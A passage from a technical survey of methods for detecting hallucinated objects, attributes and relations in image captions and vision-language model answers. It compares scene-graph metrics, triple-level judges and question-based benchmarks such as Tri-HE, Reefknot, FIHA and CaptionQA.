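Most of the refined graphs still contain the errors that DiscoSG was meant to fix. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o check each graph for the four problems, then averaged the percentage of graphs with each problem. The average was 82% for merged FACTUAL graphs, 70% for Refiner-large and 68% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. Coreference errors fell the most, from 61% of the merged graphs to 43% of the Refiner's. Errors with implied relations fell only from 77% to 74%.

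These rates overstate the problem, because a graph with 20 triples counts even if it is missing only one link. But human annotators found higher rates, averaging 77.5% for the Refiner and 92.5% for the merged graphs. They appear to have checked only about ten graphs per parser, so their figures are rough.

### D-FOIL: finding the caption with the false claim

FOIL, which Li and colleagues used to test hallucination detection, contains short captions with one word changed. Lin and colleagues built D-FOIL as a similar test for long captions. It contains 200 descriptions with hallucinated objects or relations, each paired with a version that annotators corrected with as few edits as possible. GPT-4.1 wrote a reference description of each image. A metric succeeds on a pair if it scores the corrected version higher.

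| Metric | FACTUAL, merged | Refiner-large | T5-large, whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 86.5% | 86.5% | 53.0% |
| Bi-SoftSPICE | 88.0% | 89.0% | 57.5% |
| CAPTURE | 69.5% | 74.0% | 55.0% |

The best result with the refined graphs, 89.0%, is two pairs better than the old parser's 88.0%, a difference well within the noise for a test of this size. The smaller Refiner-base did one pair worse than the old parser. Only CAPTURE improved noticeably. GPT-4o, given only the texts and no graph or image, got 91.5% by choosing the version closer to the reference.

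A parser that is 17 points more accurate made almost no difference to detection under SPICE or Bi-SoftSPICE. This is probably mostly because the test compares two nearly identical descriptions, so the parser makes nearly the same mistakes on both, and those mistakes cancel out. Suppose the corrected description has 20 graph elements, the reference has 20, and 10 match. F1 is 20/40, or 0.50. If the hallucinated version adds two false elements, its F1 is 20/42, or 0.48. A much worse parser that finds only five matches would give 0.25 and 0.24. The corrected version scores higher with either parser, as long as the parser extracts the false elements.

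There was also little room to improve. GPT-4o missed 17 pairs and Bi-SoftSPICE with the old parser missed 24. For some of the pairs that both missed, the reference may not be enough to decide the answer, in which case a better caption graph can't help.

Much of the Refiner's editing is unrelated to false claims. For example, removing (narrative, is, everyday) makes a graph more like an expert's, but both versions of the description contain the same filler.

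The earlier FOIL results partly fit this explanation. With one reference caption, replacing SPICE's parser with FACTUAL's raised SPICE's accuracy by less than half a point. The same change raised SoftSPICE's accuracy by seven points, so a better parser can help when the matching method can use it.

A parser's F1 is a poor guide to how useful it is for detection. T5-large had a higher F1 than the Refiner on the ordinary test, yet it did little better than chance on D-FOIL. Lin and colleagues attribute its failures outside the parsing test to the wide range of graph complexity there. They did not report D-FOIL results for T5-xl, the parser with the highest F1.

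D-FOIL is probably easier than checking captions in practice, because its annotators used the GPT-4.1 reference as a guide when correcting each description. That reference therefore usually contains the disputed fact, whereas ordinary references often don't.

Length also helps identify the corrected description. A rule that always prefers the longer description was right on only 2% of pairs, so the corrected version was almost never longer. A rule that prefers the shorter description might do very well, depending on how many pairs were equal in length. Metrics that penalize extra content therefore have an advantage here, which they would lose if the hallucinations were substitutions, such as "red" for "white".

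### Could the parser hide the errors it should expose?

A parser for checking captions has to preserve false claims. If the caption mentions a red hat, the caption graph must include (hat, red) even if the image shows no red hat. According to the guidelines in the paper's appendix, however, DiscoSG's annotators compared each description with its image, usually excluded descriptions with serious hallucinations, and corrected minor errors.

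The guidelines don't make clear whether the annotators corrected the text as well as the graph. The training examples remain consistent if they changed both, but if they changed only the graph, some examples could pair "a red hat" with (hat, white), which would train the parser to produce triples that don't match the text.

The parser never receives the image, so it could not learn to tell which claims are false, but it could learn which kinds of claim the annotators tended to change, such as the number of objects. It could then drop or alter those claims whether or not they were true. The expert test graphs followed the same guidelines, so a parser could lose points for faithfully extracting a false claim.

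The synthetic examples carry less of this risk. GPT-4o first removed descriptions it judged to contain hallucinations, which left little to correct. However, the model that wrote the synthetic graphs was trained on 300 of the expert graphs and may reproduce the same patterns.

The D-FOIL results suggest that the Refiner does not regularly delete false claims. If it did, the two descriptions in a pair would often produce identical graphs and accuracy would fall, but accuracy under SPICE stayed at 86.5%. The Refiner also starts from a literal sentence-by-sentence draft, so a false claim is lost only if the encoder deletes it. T5-large has no such draft. Its poor result on D-FOIL could mean that it leaves out false claims, but poor handling of dense graphs would explain the result equally well.

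A direct test would be to count the hallucinations in the graph before and after editing. D-FOIL's annotators marked where each hallucination occurs, so the test would be easy to run, but Lin and colleagues don't report such a count.

Removing false claims is useful when the graph is the reference. *FINER* (2026), a benchmark of questions about fine visual details, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to build its graphs from long human captions. A vision-language model then filters the results, and people check a sample. But applying the same filter to the caption being tested would remove the errors that the test is meant to count.

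In *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the Refiner overlooks negated attributes and relations. They used it on captions that describe missing safety equipment, such as one about a man without a face shield. For the cat photograph, "The cat is not wearing a hat" is false, but it might leave no triple to check.

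Jiang and colleagues also found that the Refiner infers relations the text doesn't state and fails to distinguish objects with the same name. The software may partly cause the second problem, because the examples in Li and colleagues' package run the Refiner with a version of the FACTUAL parser that omits the numbers separating one "men" from another.

To recover the negated claims, Jiang and colleagues delete the negation words from each sentence and parse both versions. Anything that appears only in the graph of the version without negation words must be something the caption describes as absent. They do this one sentence at a time and then combine the graphs, even though the Refiner was built to process whole descriptions.

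## Tri-HE: judging triples against an annotated graph of the image

SPICE and its successors compare a caption with reference captions, so they count a true detail as an error if none of them mentions it. *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a model's triples with an annotated graph of the image. Its benchmark, Tri-HE, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

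Tri-HE tests answers to questions about an image, such as what season it could be, judging by people's clothes, rather than captions. The method needs only a text and a graph of the image, so it should work the same way on captions, although Wu and colleagues left this to future work. The error rates don't apply to captions, because the questions require inference. For example, one model's answer produced the triple (location, suggests, popular spot for socializing), and a plain description of the same picture would probably contain fewer such claims.

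### Three kinds of error

Let V be the set of objects in the image graph, E the set of relations and G the set of whole triples. Wu and colleagues sort the false triples in an answer as follows, where a triple is (v₁, e, v₂):

| Error | Condition |
|---|---|
| Object hallucination | v₁ or v₂ is not in V |
| Relation hallucination | v₁ and v₂ are in V, but e is not in E |
| Prediction error | v₁ and v₂ are in V and e is in E, but (v₁, e, v₂) is not in G |

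A prediction error therefore wrongly combines things that are all in the picture, and Wu and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination.

In the cat photograph, V contains cat, hat and table, and E contains "wearing" and "under". The table below sorts the caption's three triples and a rewording of one of them.

| Claim | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (cat, holding, hat) | relation hallucination | "holding" is not in E |
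| (cat, on, table) | relation hallucination | "on" is not in E |
| (table, under, cat) | prediction error | "under" is in E, but G has the cat under the table |
| (cat, beside, cup) | object hallucination | there is no cup in V |

The claims (cat, on, table) and (table, under, cat) mean the same thing and are both false, but only the first counts as a hallucination under these definitions. A model could lower its hallucination rate by writing "a table under a cat" instead of "a cat on a table".

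The category also depends on unrelated parts of the picture. If the photograph included a lamp on a shelf, "on" would be in E, and (cat, on, table) would become a prediction error. Most pictures show one object on another, so under a strict reading of the definitions, many false claims that use common relations would count as prediction errors rather than hallucinations.

Tri-HE has no separate category for attribute errors such as the red hat. Wu and colleagues allow an object to be a phrase that includes attributes, so the caption could yield (cat, holding, red hat). The picture contains a hat but not a red one, so this triple counts as an object hallucination, and its wrong relation isn't counted. The extracting model might instead produce (hat, is, red), in which case "red" is the absent object, or it might omit the colour, and the colour error would be missed.

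This gap comes from the definitions, not from a lack of data. Tri-HE takes its images and graphs from GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs. Each object in GQA's graphs has about one to three attributes, such as colour, shape or material (Hudson and Manning, 2019).

### From triples to rates

Wu and colleagues calculate two hallucination rates:

Question-level rate = average, over all questions, of (hallucinated triples ÷ all triples in the answer)

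Image-level rate = average, over all images, of the question-level rate for that image's questions

Suppose one image has two questions, with rates of 100% and 50%, and another has a single question with a rate of 0%. The question-level rate is 50%, while the image-level rate is 37.5%, the average of 75% and 0%.

If the cat caption were an answer, all three of its triples would be hallucinations, for a rate of 100%. SPICE's precision for the same caption is 0.44, because SPICE also counts the correctly named cat, hat and table, while Tri-HE counts only whole triples. The accurate caption "A grey cat" might have no triples, and its rate would then be undefined (0 ÷ 0).

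Averaging by question is meant to make models comparable even if some mention many more objects than others. Every answer gets the same weight, however long it is. But a model can still score well by making one safe claim per answer, since neither rate counts omissions. To check the effect of length, Wu and colleagues cut the answers off after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and recalculated the rates. The rates changed, but the models' ranking stayed the same for cutoffs of 10 tokens or more.

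### Two judges that never see the image

Exact matching would reject (table, above, cat), which is true but worded differently in the graph. Wu and colleagues tried two judges that are more flexible. Both use only the graph's text.

One is an entailment judge, meant to decide whether one text follows from another. It works in three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the claim and every triple in the image graph, and keep the triples that score above 0.5. If none do, keep the three most similar.
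2. Join these triples into one text and score how well it supports the claim.
3. Label the claim a hallucination if the score is below 0.6.

Wu and colleagues chose both thresholds by looking at examples from 10 images. The judge doesn't identify which part of a triple is wrong, so it gives only an overall rate.

For this judge, the Tri-HE paper links to all-mpnet-base-v2, which is a sentence-embedding model like the one in SoftSPICE, not an entailment model. If the second step also used it, "cat on table" might pass because it is so similar to "cat under table".

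The other judge is GPT-4. It receives the triples of the image graph, a list of the objects in the image and one claim. It is prompted to answer "yes" if the claim appears in the graph or follows from it, which should let it accept (table, above, cat). If it answers "no", it must pick the first object, the second object or the relation as the unsupported part.

The prompt is lenient. It allows inferences from common associations, gives more latitude to phrases like "could be", and treats objects of the same kind as equal, so "woman" and "man" both count as "person". The last rule prevents false alarms over synonyms, but it could also let through a caption that calls a man a woman.

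GPT-4 has no option to label a triple as a prediction error. It should find (table, under, cat) unsupported, and the nearest available label is "relation". Each model's published object and relation rates add up almost exactly to its overall rate, so the relation rates probably include prediction errors. In practice, then, the loophole in the definitions doesn't keep these errors from being counted, but the published relation rates cover more than relation hallucination as Wu and colleagues define it.

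### Building the image graphs

The GQA graphs are a cleaned version of Visual Genome's. Hudson and Manning reduced the annotators' free wording to 2,690 classes of objects, attributes and relations. They also removed inaccurate or unnatural relations, using object detectors, word statistics and some manual editing.

Many graphs still lacked relations that Tri-HE needed. Wu and colleagues selected 300 clear images with at least five relations each. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, then wrote 10 questions for each image, along with answers and the triples that explained the reasoning. Three people checked the results and discarded bad questions and answers. The valid triples were added to the image graphs.

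This left 1,226 questions, about four for each image, so roughly 60% of the original questions failed the check. The finished graphs have 19.1 triples on average. The checkers also worked on a shared set of 100 question-answer pairs, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.62. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also works for more than two people.

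The added triples fill gaps in the graphs unevenly, because they record the facts that GPT-4V used to answer its own questions. The graphs will therefore support more of the claims made by a model that reasons like GPT-4V than by one that reaches the same answer from other details. On a subset of 25 images, GPT-4V had a lower overall hallucination rate than all the open models. This may be partly because GPT-4V helped write the questions and extend the graphs.

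### Were relations really harder than objects?

These are image-level rates, in percent, for models released between 2023 and early 2025. Wu and colleagues used Llama 3.3, an open language model, as the judge for the later models because OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-4 they had been using.

| Model | Object, GPT-4 judge | Relation, GPT-4 judge | Object, Llama judge | Relation, Llama judge |
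|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.3 | 25.3 | – | – |
| InstructBLIP | 22.2 | 24.5 | – | – |
| LLaVA | 19.9 | 22.5 | – | – |
| Shikra | 18.6 | 23.7 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.6 | 22.0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 22.3 | 17.9 | 23.3 | 13.5 |
| InternLM-X2 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 19.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | – | – | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| InternVL2.5 | – | – | 17.2 | 12.2 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, relation errors were more common than object errors in five of the seven models, by two to five percentage points. Wu and colleagues concluded that relation hallucination was the more serious problem and that earlier benchmarks had neglected it.

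With Llama 3.3 as the judge, object errors outnumbered relation errors in all four models. The newer models are not the only reason. For InternLM-X2, changing the judge moved the object rate by one point but cut the relation rate from 20.6% to 12.5%, which put it below the object rate. The original finding that relation errors are more common therefore depends heavily on how strictly GPT-4 judged relations.

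Abstract phrases in the answers may also inflate the object rates. "Popular spot for socializing", for example, counts as an invented object because the graph contains nothing of that name.

Wu and colleagues also ranked the pairs of objects in each model's answers by frequency and recalculated the relation rate for the most frequent 20%. It fell for all six models they examined, and for LLaVA-1.5 it fell from 22.0% to 18.4%. They suggest that models have learned the plausible relations between familiar objects. If so, many relation errors will involve unusual pairs, which annotators may also have described less often.

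### How far the judges agree with people

To compare the judges with people, Wu and colleagues had annotators rate seven models' answers about 20 images on a scale from 1 (entirely hallucinated) to 5 (no hallucination). The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.66. The researchers then calculated the Pearson correlation between these ratings and each judge's hallucination rates, running each judge once on whole sentences and once on triples.

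| Model | GPT-4, sentences | GPT-4, triples | Entailment, sentences | Entailment, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Shikra | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| InternLM-X2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4V | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

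GPT-4's judgments correlated better with people's on triples than on sentences for every model's answers, by 0.11 on average. The entailment judge did worse than GPT-4 throughout, and on MiniGPT-4's answers it agreed with people better when it judged sentences. Wu and colleagues write that triples did better with both judges, but overlook this exception. Llama 3.3 also did better on triples, but its correlations were generally lower than GPT-4's. Llama 3.3's correlation for GPT-4V's answers was 0.55.

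The sample is small. At four questions per image, each model would have given about 80 answers, and a correlation of 0.66 on that many has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.77. Still, the advantage of triples is more convincing than the individual figures, because the rating scale should have favoured sentences. The instructions defined a score of 3 as an answer in which half the sentences were hallucinated.

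The annotators rated whole answers and did not label errors as object or relation errors. The study therefore supports the overall rates but not the split between the two types, where the GPT-4 and Llama judges differ most.

### Triples against sentences in text

*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) found a similar advantage for triples in a text-only setting. People labelled 11,000 triples from 2,100 answers by seven language models, comparing each triple with a reference text. Seven automatic checkers then judged the same answers in units of different sizes. An answer counted as false if any unit in it was false.

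On average across the seven checkers, judging sentences instead of whole answers raised the F1 score by about 5 points, and judging triples raised it by about 10. Judging short phrases scored 3.5 points lower than judging sentences, partly because phrases from the same sentence can overlap. This test probably favours triples, since the correct labels came from people who had judged triples. Triples also did better on Wu and colleagues' rating scale, which tended to work against them.

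Each triple contains one claim, so a judge can mark a false detail separately even when the rest of the sentence is true. "A grey cat holding a red hat sits on a table" mixes true and false claims, and a judge giving the whole sentence one label must decide how much the errors matter.

Hu and colleagues use three labels instead of two. A claim can follow from the reference, contradict it, or be neutral if the reference doesn't settle it. For the cat caption, (cat, on, table) would be a contradiction and (cat, beside, cup) would be neutral, whereas both count as hallucinations in Tri-HE. As a checker, Claude 2 tended to mark neutral claims as contradictions, and its F1 for the neutral label was below 20%. Hu and colleagues think it relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

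They also found the triple format too rigid for some facts. For example, (Trump, president of, US) was true in 2018 and false in 2022, but the triple has no place for the date.

### The same comparison for captions

Around the same time, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models via Directed Scene Graph for Comprehensive Image Captioning*, used annotated image graphs to score captions. For each of the 560 images in their benchmark, CompreCap, people outlined the objects and described their attributes and the main relations between them. Lu and colleagues kept only images whose outlined objects covered at least 95% of the picture, so these graphs should omit fewer large objects than Visual Genome's.

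A program finds the caption's nouns and matches them to the annotated objects, without turning the caption into a graph. It then collects the sentences that mention each object, and the language model Llama 3 rates from 0 to 5 how well they express the object's annotated attributes. Llama 3 rates relations the same way, using the sentences that mention both objects. Objects make up 25% of the final score, attributes 35% and relations 40%.

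Unlike Tri-HE, CompreCap rates attributes, such as the colour of the hat. A caption that calls the hat red should get a low attribute rating if the hat is annotated as white. But a caption that doesn't mention the colour should also get a low rating, so the score mixes hallucinations with omissions. The invented cup doesn't lower the score, because the score covers only annotated objects.

Even so, the scores agreed closely with people's ratings of ten models and of human captions, with a Kendall's tau of 0.93. That figure is based on only 11 averages, so it is weak evidence of agreement on single captions. In a more informative test, Llama 3 received the same annotations as continuous text and graded each caption as a whole. Tau fell to 0.31, and Llama 3 rated the human captions below those of most models. The judge and the facts were the same, so most of the difference in agreement came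 from breaking the comparison into parts. *EXPLORE-Bench* (2026) has since adapted this scoring to test whether models can predict and describe how a scene will look later.

### Reefknot: turning the graph into questions

*Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the image graph instead of the model's text. It turns Visual Genome triples into 21,880 yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions about 11,084 images. Four experts reviewed the questions and removed those a model could answer without the picture, such as "Is the window on the wall?"

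For the cat photograph, a yes/no question might be "Is the cat on the table?" For an open question, the model would have to say how the cat and the table are related in a fixed form, such as "cat is under table". DeBERTa, an entailment model, then compares the reply with the annotation and accepts it only if each follows from the other. People agreed with its decisions in more than 95% of the examples they checked.

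This rule is so strict that if the annotation is "rain is falling on roof", the true reply "rain is on roof" counts as a hallucination. This strictness helps to explain the high error rates on open questions, where even GPT-4o, the best model overall, failed on 42.7% of spatial relations and 48.8% of relations that describe actions.

Zheng and colleagues report that models had more trouble with spatial relations, such as "on" and "behind", than with actions, such as "eating". Nearly all the models showed this pattern on yes/no questions, and all of them did on multiple-choice questions. But on open questions, six of the twelve did worse on actions.

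Zheng and colleagues also compared results on Reefknot with those on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether objects are present, and found that relation hallucination can be more severe than object hallucination. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' original conclusion, but the two benchmarks use different questions and images, so part of the gap could come from Reefknot's questions being harder.

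Wu and colleagues object that fixed answer formats favour models that are good at short replies. Zheng and colleagues removed the format, and LLaVA's error rate on spatial relations rose from 68% to 93%. But they also replaced DeBERTa with GPT-4o-mini as the judge for that test, which may account for part of the increase.

The larger difference from Tri-HE is that Reefknot takes the claims it tests from annotations instead of from the model's own output. It can test whether a model correctly identifies the cat as under the table, even if the model's own description would have left out the table. But its questions cover only pairs of objects that the annotators recorded, so it would never detect the invented cup.

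## CutPaste&Find and question trees: asking the image about each triple

Tri-HE, CompreCap and Reefknot all need image graphs annotated by people, and most images have none. Without a graph, a program can check each claim against the image itself. It parses the caption as before, but instead of looking for (cat, on, table) in a graph, it uses a vision model to check whether the cat is on the table. This avoids false alarms caused by gaps in the annotation, but the vision model's mistakes can cause others.

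### How CutPaste&Find checks a claim

*CutPaste&Find* (2025) describes a detector built entirely from existing models, with no further training. The detector runs offline, whereas two earlier systems, Woodpecker and LogicCheckGPT, make four to six calls to OpenAI's models for every sentence they check.

1. **Parse.** The FACTUAL parser extracts objects, attributes and triples from the text.
2. **Detect.** Grounding DINO, an object detector that can search for any noun, looks for each object and draws a box around it.
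3. **Ask.** BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, receives a yes/no question for each attribute and triple, such as "Is the hat red?" If the detector found no cup, BLIP-2 is also asked whether there is one. The score is the probability that BLIP-2 assigns to the word "yes".
4. **Compare.** The program retrieves example pictures of the same thing and measures how closely the image resembles them, using embeddings from the vision model CLIP.

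The example pictures come from Visual Genome. The researchers cut out the boxes that annotators had drawn and sorted the crops by the object, object with an attribute, or triple they show. To check the red hat in the cat caption, the program would compare the hat in the photograph with crops of red hats.

Raw scores are often low even for true claims, so the program divides each one by a scaling factor d:

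scaled score = raw score ÷ d

For the comparison step, d is the highest similarity between any two of the retrieved examples. For the questions, d is the highest "yes" probability BLIP-2 gives to the same question about any of the examples. One picture of a real wooden medicine cabinet scored only 0.558, while the example pictures scored between 0.383 and 0.805. Dividing by 0.805 raises the score to 0.69.

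Scaling also raises the scores of false claims, because d is normally below 1. It helps by making scores comparable, so one cutoff can work both for things the models recognize easily and for things they don't. But because d is a maximum, a single example that scores close to 1 is enough to cancel the adjustment. The researchers didn't test the system without the scaling factor or the example pictures, so it isn't clear how much either contributes.

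### Results on POPE and R-Bench

Half of the objects in POPE's yes/no questions are absent from the image. The random split uses absent objects chosen at random, the popular split uses common ones, and the adversarial split uses ones that often appear alongside the objects in the image. R-Bench has 11,651 yes/no questions about relations. Its image-level questions concern the whole scene, and its instance-level questions concern particular objects marked with boxes or outlines.

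The results below treat "yes" as the positive answer, so low precision means the system accepted many false claims. Since half of the claims in each test were true, the share of false claims that the system accepted equals recall × (1 ÷ precision − 1). All figures are percentages.

| Test | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE adversarial, 50 images | 94.67 | 92.95 | 96.67 | 7 |
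| POPE random, full set | 86.80 | 86.46 | 87.27 | 14 |
| POPE popular, full set | 89.83 | 91.99 | 87.27 | 8 |
| POPE adversarial, full set | 81.26 | 77.92 | 87.27 | 25 |
| R-Bench, image level | 79.00 | 74.58 | 88.00 | 30 |
| R-Bench, instance level | 72.33 | 66.67 | 89.33 | 45 |

The headline result of 94.67% comes from 300 questions about 50 images. On the full POPE benchmark of 9,000 questions, adversarial accuracy fell to 81.26%. The drop is much too large to be chance variation in a random sample of 300 questions, so the lower figure is the better guide.

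Relations were harder for the system, which accepted 30% of the false ones at image level and 45% at instance level. It still did better than the systems it was compared with. Woodpecker, for example, scored 55.00% and 56.67% on the same tests, barely better than guessing.

Neither benchmark contains captions. A program rewrote each question as a one-sentence claim, so "Is there a dog in the image?" became "There is a dog in the image." The parser therefore never had to link "the animal" in one sentence to "the cat" in another, as it would in a long caption. The POPE claims have no attributes or relations, so POPE mostly tests how well the detector and BLIP-2 judge whether objects exist.

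Parsing can lose information even from a single sentence. For a claim about trees without lights outside a strip mall, *CutPaste&Find* confirmed the trees, the mall and their positions, but never checked for lights. For a claim about two women playing table tennis against each other, it confirmed that women were playing table tennis but did not check the "against each other" part.

### Questions that depend on other questions

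A program that asks separately about the cup and about (cat, beside, cup) can get contradictory answers. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that correctly found no car in a picture and then answered "yes" when asked if the car was playing soccer.

Their method was designed to check whether a generated image matches its prompt, but a caption can take the place of the prompt. It is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired breaking a sentence into claims that can't be divided further. A language model lists these claims, turns each one into a yes/no question, and records which questions depend on others. For example, "Is the motorcycle blue?" depends on "Is there a motorcycle?" A question about a relation depends on the questions about both objects, so the structure isn't strictly a tree.

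Experts who checked the questions for 30 prompts judged that 96.5% asked about a single fact and that all the dependencies were valid. For TIFA, an earlier method, 78.5% of questions asked about a single fact.

Once the answer to a question is "no", the questions that depend on it are skipped. The missing cup can still count as more than one error, because Cho and colleagues count every skipped question as a "no" by default. Their published code still runs every question through the model, then sets the scores of the skipped questions to zero and includes them in the average. They also tested a version that leaves skipped questions out of the calculation.

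The cat caption has nine questions. Suppose the model answers them all correctly, except that it says the cat is beside the missing cup.

| Scoring rule | "Yes" answers | Questions counted | Score | Errors from the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat count, correct answers | 4 | 9 | 0.44 | 2 |
| Flat count, contradictory answer | 5 | 9 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Dependencies, default | 4 | 9 | 0.44 | 2 |
| Dependencies, skipped questions dropped | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 1 |

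The default therefore prevents contradictions but not double counting.

### How much should an invented cup cost?

The choice of rule matters more when a caption describes an invented object in detail. The correct caption "A grey cat wearing a white hat sits under a table" has seven elements. Adding "beside a cup" lowers its score to 7/9, or 0.78, under the default rule. Adding "beside a chipped blue cup" instead lowers it to 7/11, or 0.64, although there is still only one invented object. Dropping skipped questions gives both captions a score of 7/8, or 0.88.

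Dropping them makes sense for counting how many objects a model invented. The default is better for measuring how much of a caption is unreliable, since a reader who believes in the chipped blue cup has also been misled about its color and condition.

Dropping questions can also discard useful information. If the caption calls the cat a dog, the answer to "Is there a dog?" is "no", and the program never checks whether the animal is grey, wears a hat or is under the table, though all three are true of the cat. The default rule, like SPICE, marks all three claims false.

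The answering model's mistakes spread in the same way. If it misses the hat, the default rule also rejects the hat's colour and the claim that the cat is wearing it, so a fully correct caption scores 4/7, or 0.57. Dropping the skipped questions raises the score to 4/5.

Cho and colleagues compared the rules using PaLI, a Google model that answers questions about images. The first row gives the rank correlation between image scores and people's 1-to-5 ratings, and the second the share of individual answers that matched people's answers.

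| Measure | No dependencies | Default | Skipped questions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.561 |
| Matching answers | 65.2% | 73.8% | 71.4% |

Dependencies made almost no difference to the overall scores, but they brought individual answers closer to people's. Part of that gain may come from the annotators marking questions about missing objects as invalid instead of answering them, which is close to what the dependency rule does automatically.

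With the default rule, PaLI's answers matched people's on 83.0% of questions about objects, 77.2% about relations and 62.3% about attributes. Agreement on attributes varied widely, from 83.6% for colour to 13.7% for written text. PaLI nearly always marked the text in an image as correct if the image contained any text.

### FIHA: when one wrong answer fails the whole tree

*FIHA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses question trees to test vision-language models by asking them the questions directly, without using their own captions.

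FIHA generates questions without a large language model or human annotation. It can extract facts from the image itself, using Grounding DINO to find objects and attributes and RelTR, a scene graph model, to predict relations. It can also extract the same kinds of facts from a caption, which BLIP-2 writes if the image has none. Templates turn the facts into questions, some of which name a false object, attribute or relation to test whether the model being evaluated wrongly confirms it. The benchmark has about 50,000 questions on 700 images from COCO, Visual Genome and a collection of foggy street scenes. For COCO images, annotators found that the expected answers were correct for 98.2% of image-based questions and 96.0% of caption-based ones.

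Each tree has a question about an object's existence at the root and questions about its attributes and relations below. If the model answers the root question wrong, FIHA marks every answer in the tree wrong. In the cat photograph, a model that answered that there was no cat would also be marked wrong on the questions about its colour, its hat and its position, so one error would count as four.

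This rule reduced GPT-4V's accuracy by 6.0% and LLaVA-1.5-13B's by 2.7%, but mPLUG-Owl's by 29.6% and MiniGPT-4's by 62.6%. Yan and colleagues argue that the weaker models often failed at the root and had been getting credit for later answers they might have guessed. That may be true, but the rule also widens the gap between models by counting the same mistake repeatedly.

The tree rule also complicates comparisons between kinds of error, because some of the errors it counts as attribute or relation errors are really object errors. On caption-based questions about COCO images, GPT-4V answered 90.8% of object questions correctly, 83.6% of attribute questions and 66.2% of relation questions. Yan and colleagues conclude that relations are the hardest, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from relations themselves.

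### Asking the caption about the image

Questions based on a caption can't reveal what it leaves out. To find omissions, the questions have to come from the image, and a language model then answers them from the caption alone, as in *SC-Captioner*'s test of relations. (PoSh, a metric described later, takes its questions from a reference text instead.)

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, an average of 50.3 per image. The images include everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. OpenAI models wrote the questions, and a language model without access to the images helped remove those answerable from general knowledge. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the answers, and people reviewed any question that either model flagged or that the two answered differently. In samples of 50 questions per type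 of image, this process raised the share of sound questions from 86–88% to 95–100%.

The language model Qwen2.5-72B reads each caption and answers the questions. Except on yes/no questions, it can reply that the caption doesn't contain the answer. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0, and a "cannot answer" reply scores slightly more than random guessing would:

"cannot answer" score = 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of ordinary options

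If there are four possible colours for the cat's hat, a caption that says "white" scores 1, one that doesn't mention the colour scores 0.30, and one that says "red" scores 0. A hallucination therefore scores lower than an omission, but an uninformative caption would still score about 0.30 on four-option questions.

GPT-5 answered nearly 98% of the questions correctly from the images. When the reader had only GPT-5's captions, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower. The drop was 32.4 points for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a much smaller model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 points apart when answering from the images, but 17.2 points apart when the reader used their captions. A model can evidently recognize many things it doesn't mention in a caption.

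Longer captions improved accuracy, but only up to a point. Asking for a detailed description instead of a very short one increased the average length from 21 words to 317 and raised accuracy by 33.8 points. Asking for a very long description increased the average length to 471 words but raised accuracy by only another 0.35 points. Giving the models a list of topics to cover made the captions longer still but lowered accuracy by 10.8 points on average, because the models tended to fill in the list with little detail.

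*CapProbe* (August 2026) asks more questions per image and ties each one to a part of the image. Segmentation models divided 346 images into 1,868 regions, including backgrounds such as sky and walls. Gemini 3.1 Pro described each region, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrote questions from the descriptions. Three annotators spent 200 hours checking them. The final set has 25,650 questions, or about 74 per image.

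These are some of the results, with Qwen3-32B as the reader. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Captions by | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7% | 5.0% | 26.3% | 561 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.1% | 4.6% | 32.4% | 433 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 3.9% | 41.7% | 349 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5% | 3.1% | 49.5% | 222 |
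| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 2.0% | 63.6% | 173 |

The models differed mainly in how much they left out. When the reader answered, it was right 93–94% of the time for all five. Longer captions led to more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

The reader may misunderstand a correct caption or guess when it should decline, so the "wrong" column is not a hallucination rate. The scores also depend heavily on the reader. Gemini's captions scored 68.7% with Qwen3-32B, 43.3% with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 78.2% with Llama-3.1-8B, although the three captioning models tested with all these readers stayed in the same order. *CapProbe* attributes most of the difference to how readily each reader declines to answer.

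As with Reefknot, this kind of test can miss an invented object, because CapProbe's questions concern only regions that exist. CaptionQA has some questions about plausible but absent objects, but its writers can't anticipate everything a model might invent. Checking a caption for both inventions and omissions therefore takes questions drawn from the caption and answered from the image, as well as questions drawn from the image and answered from the caption.

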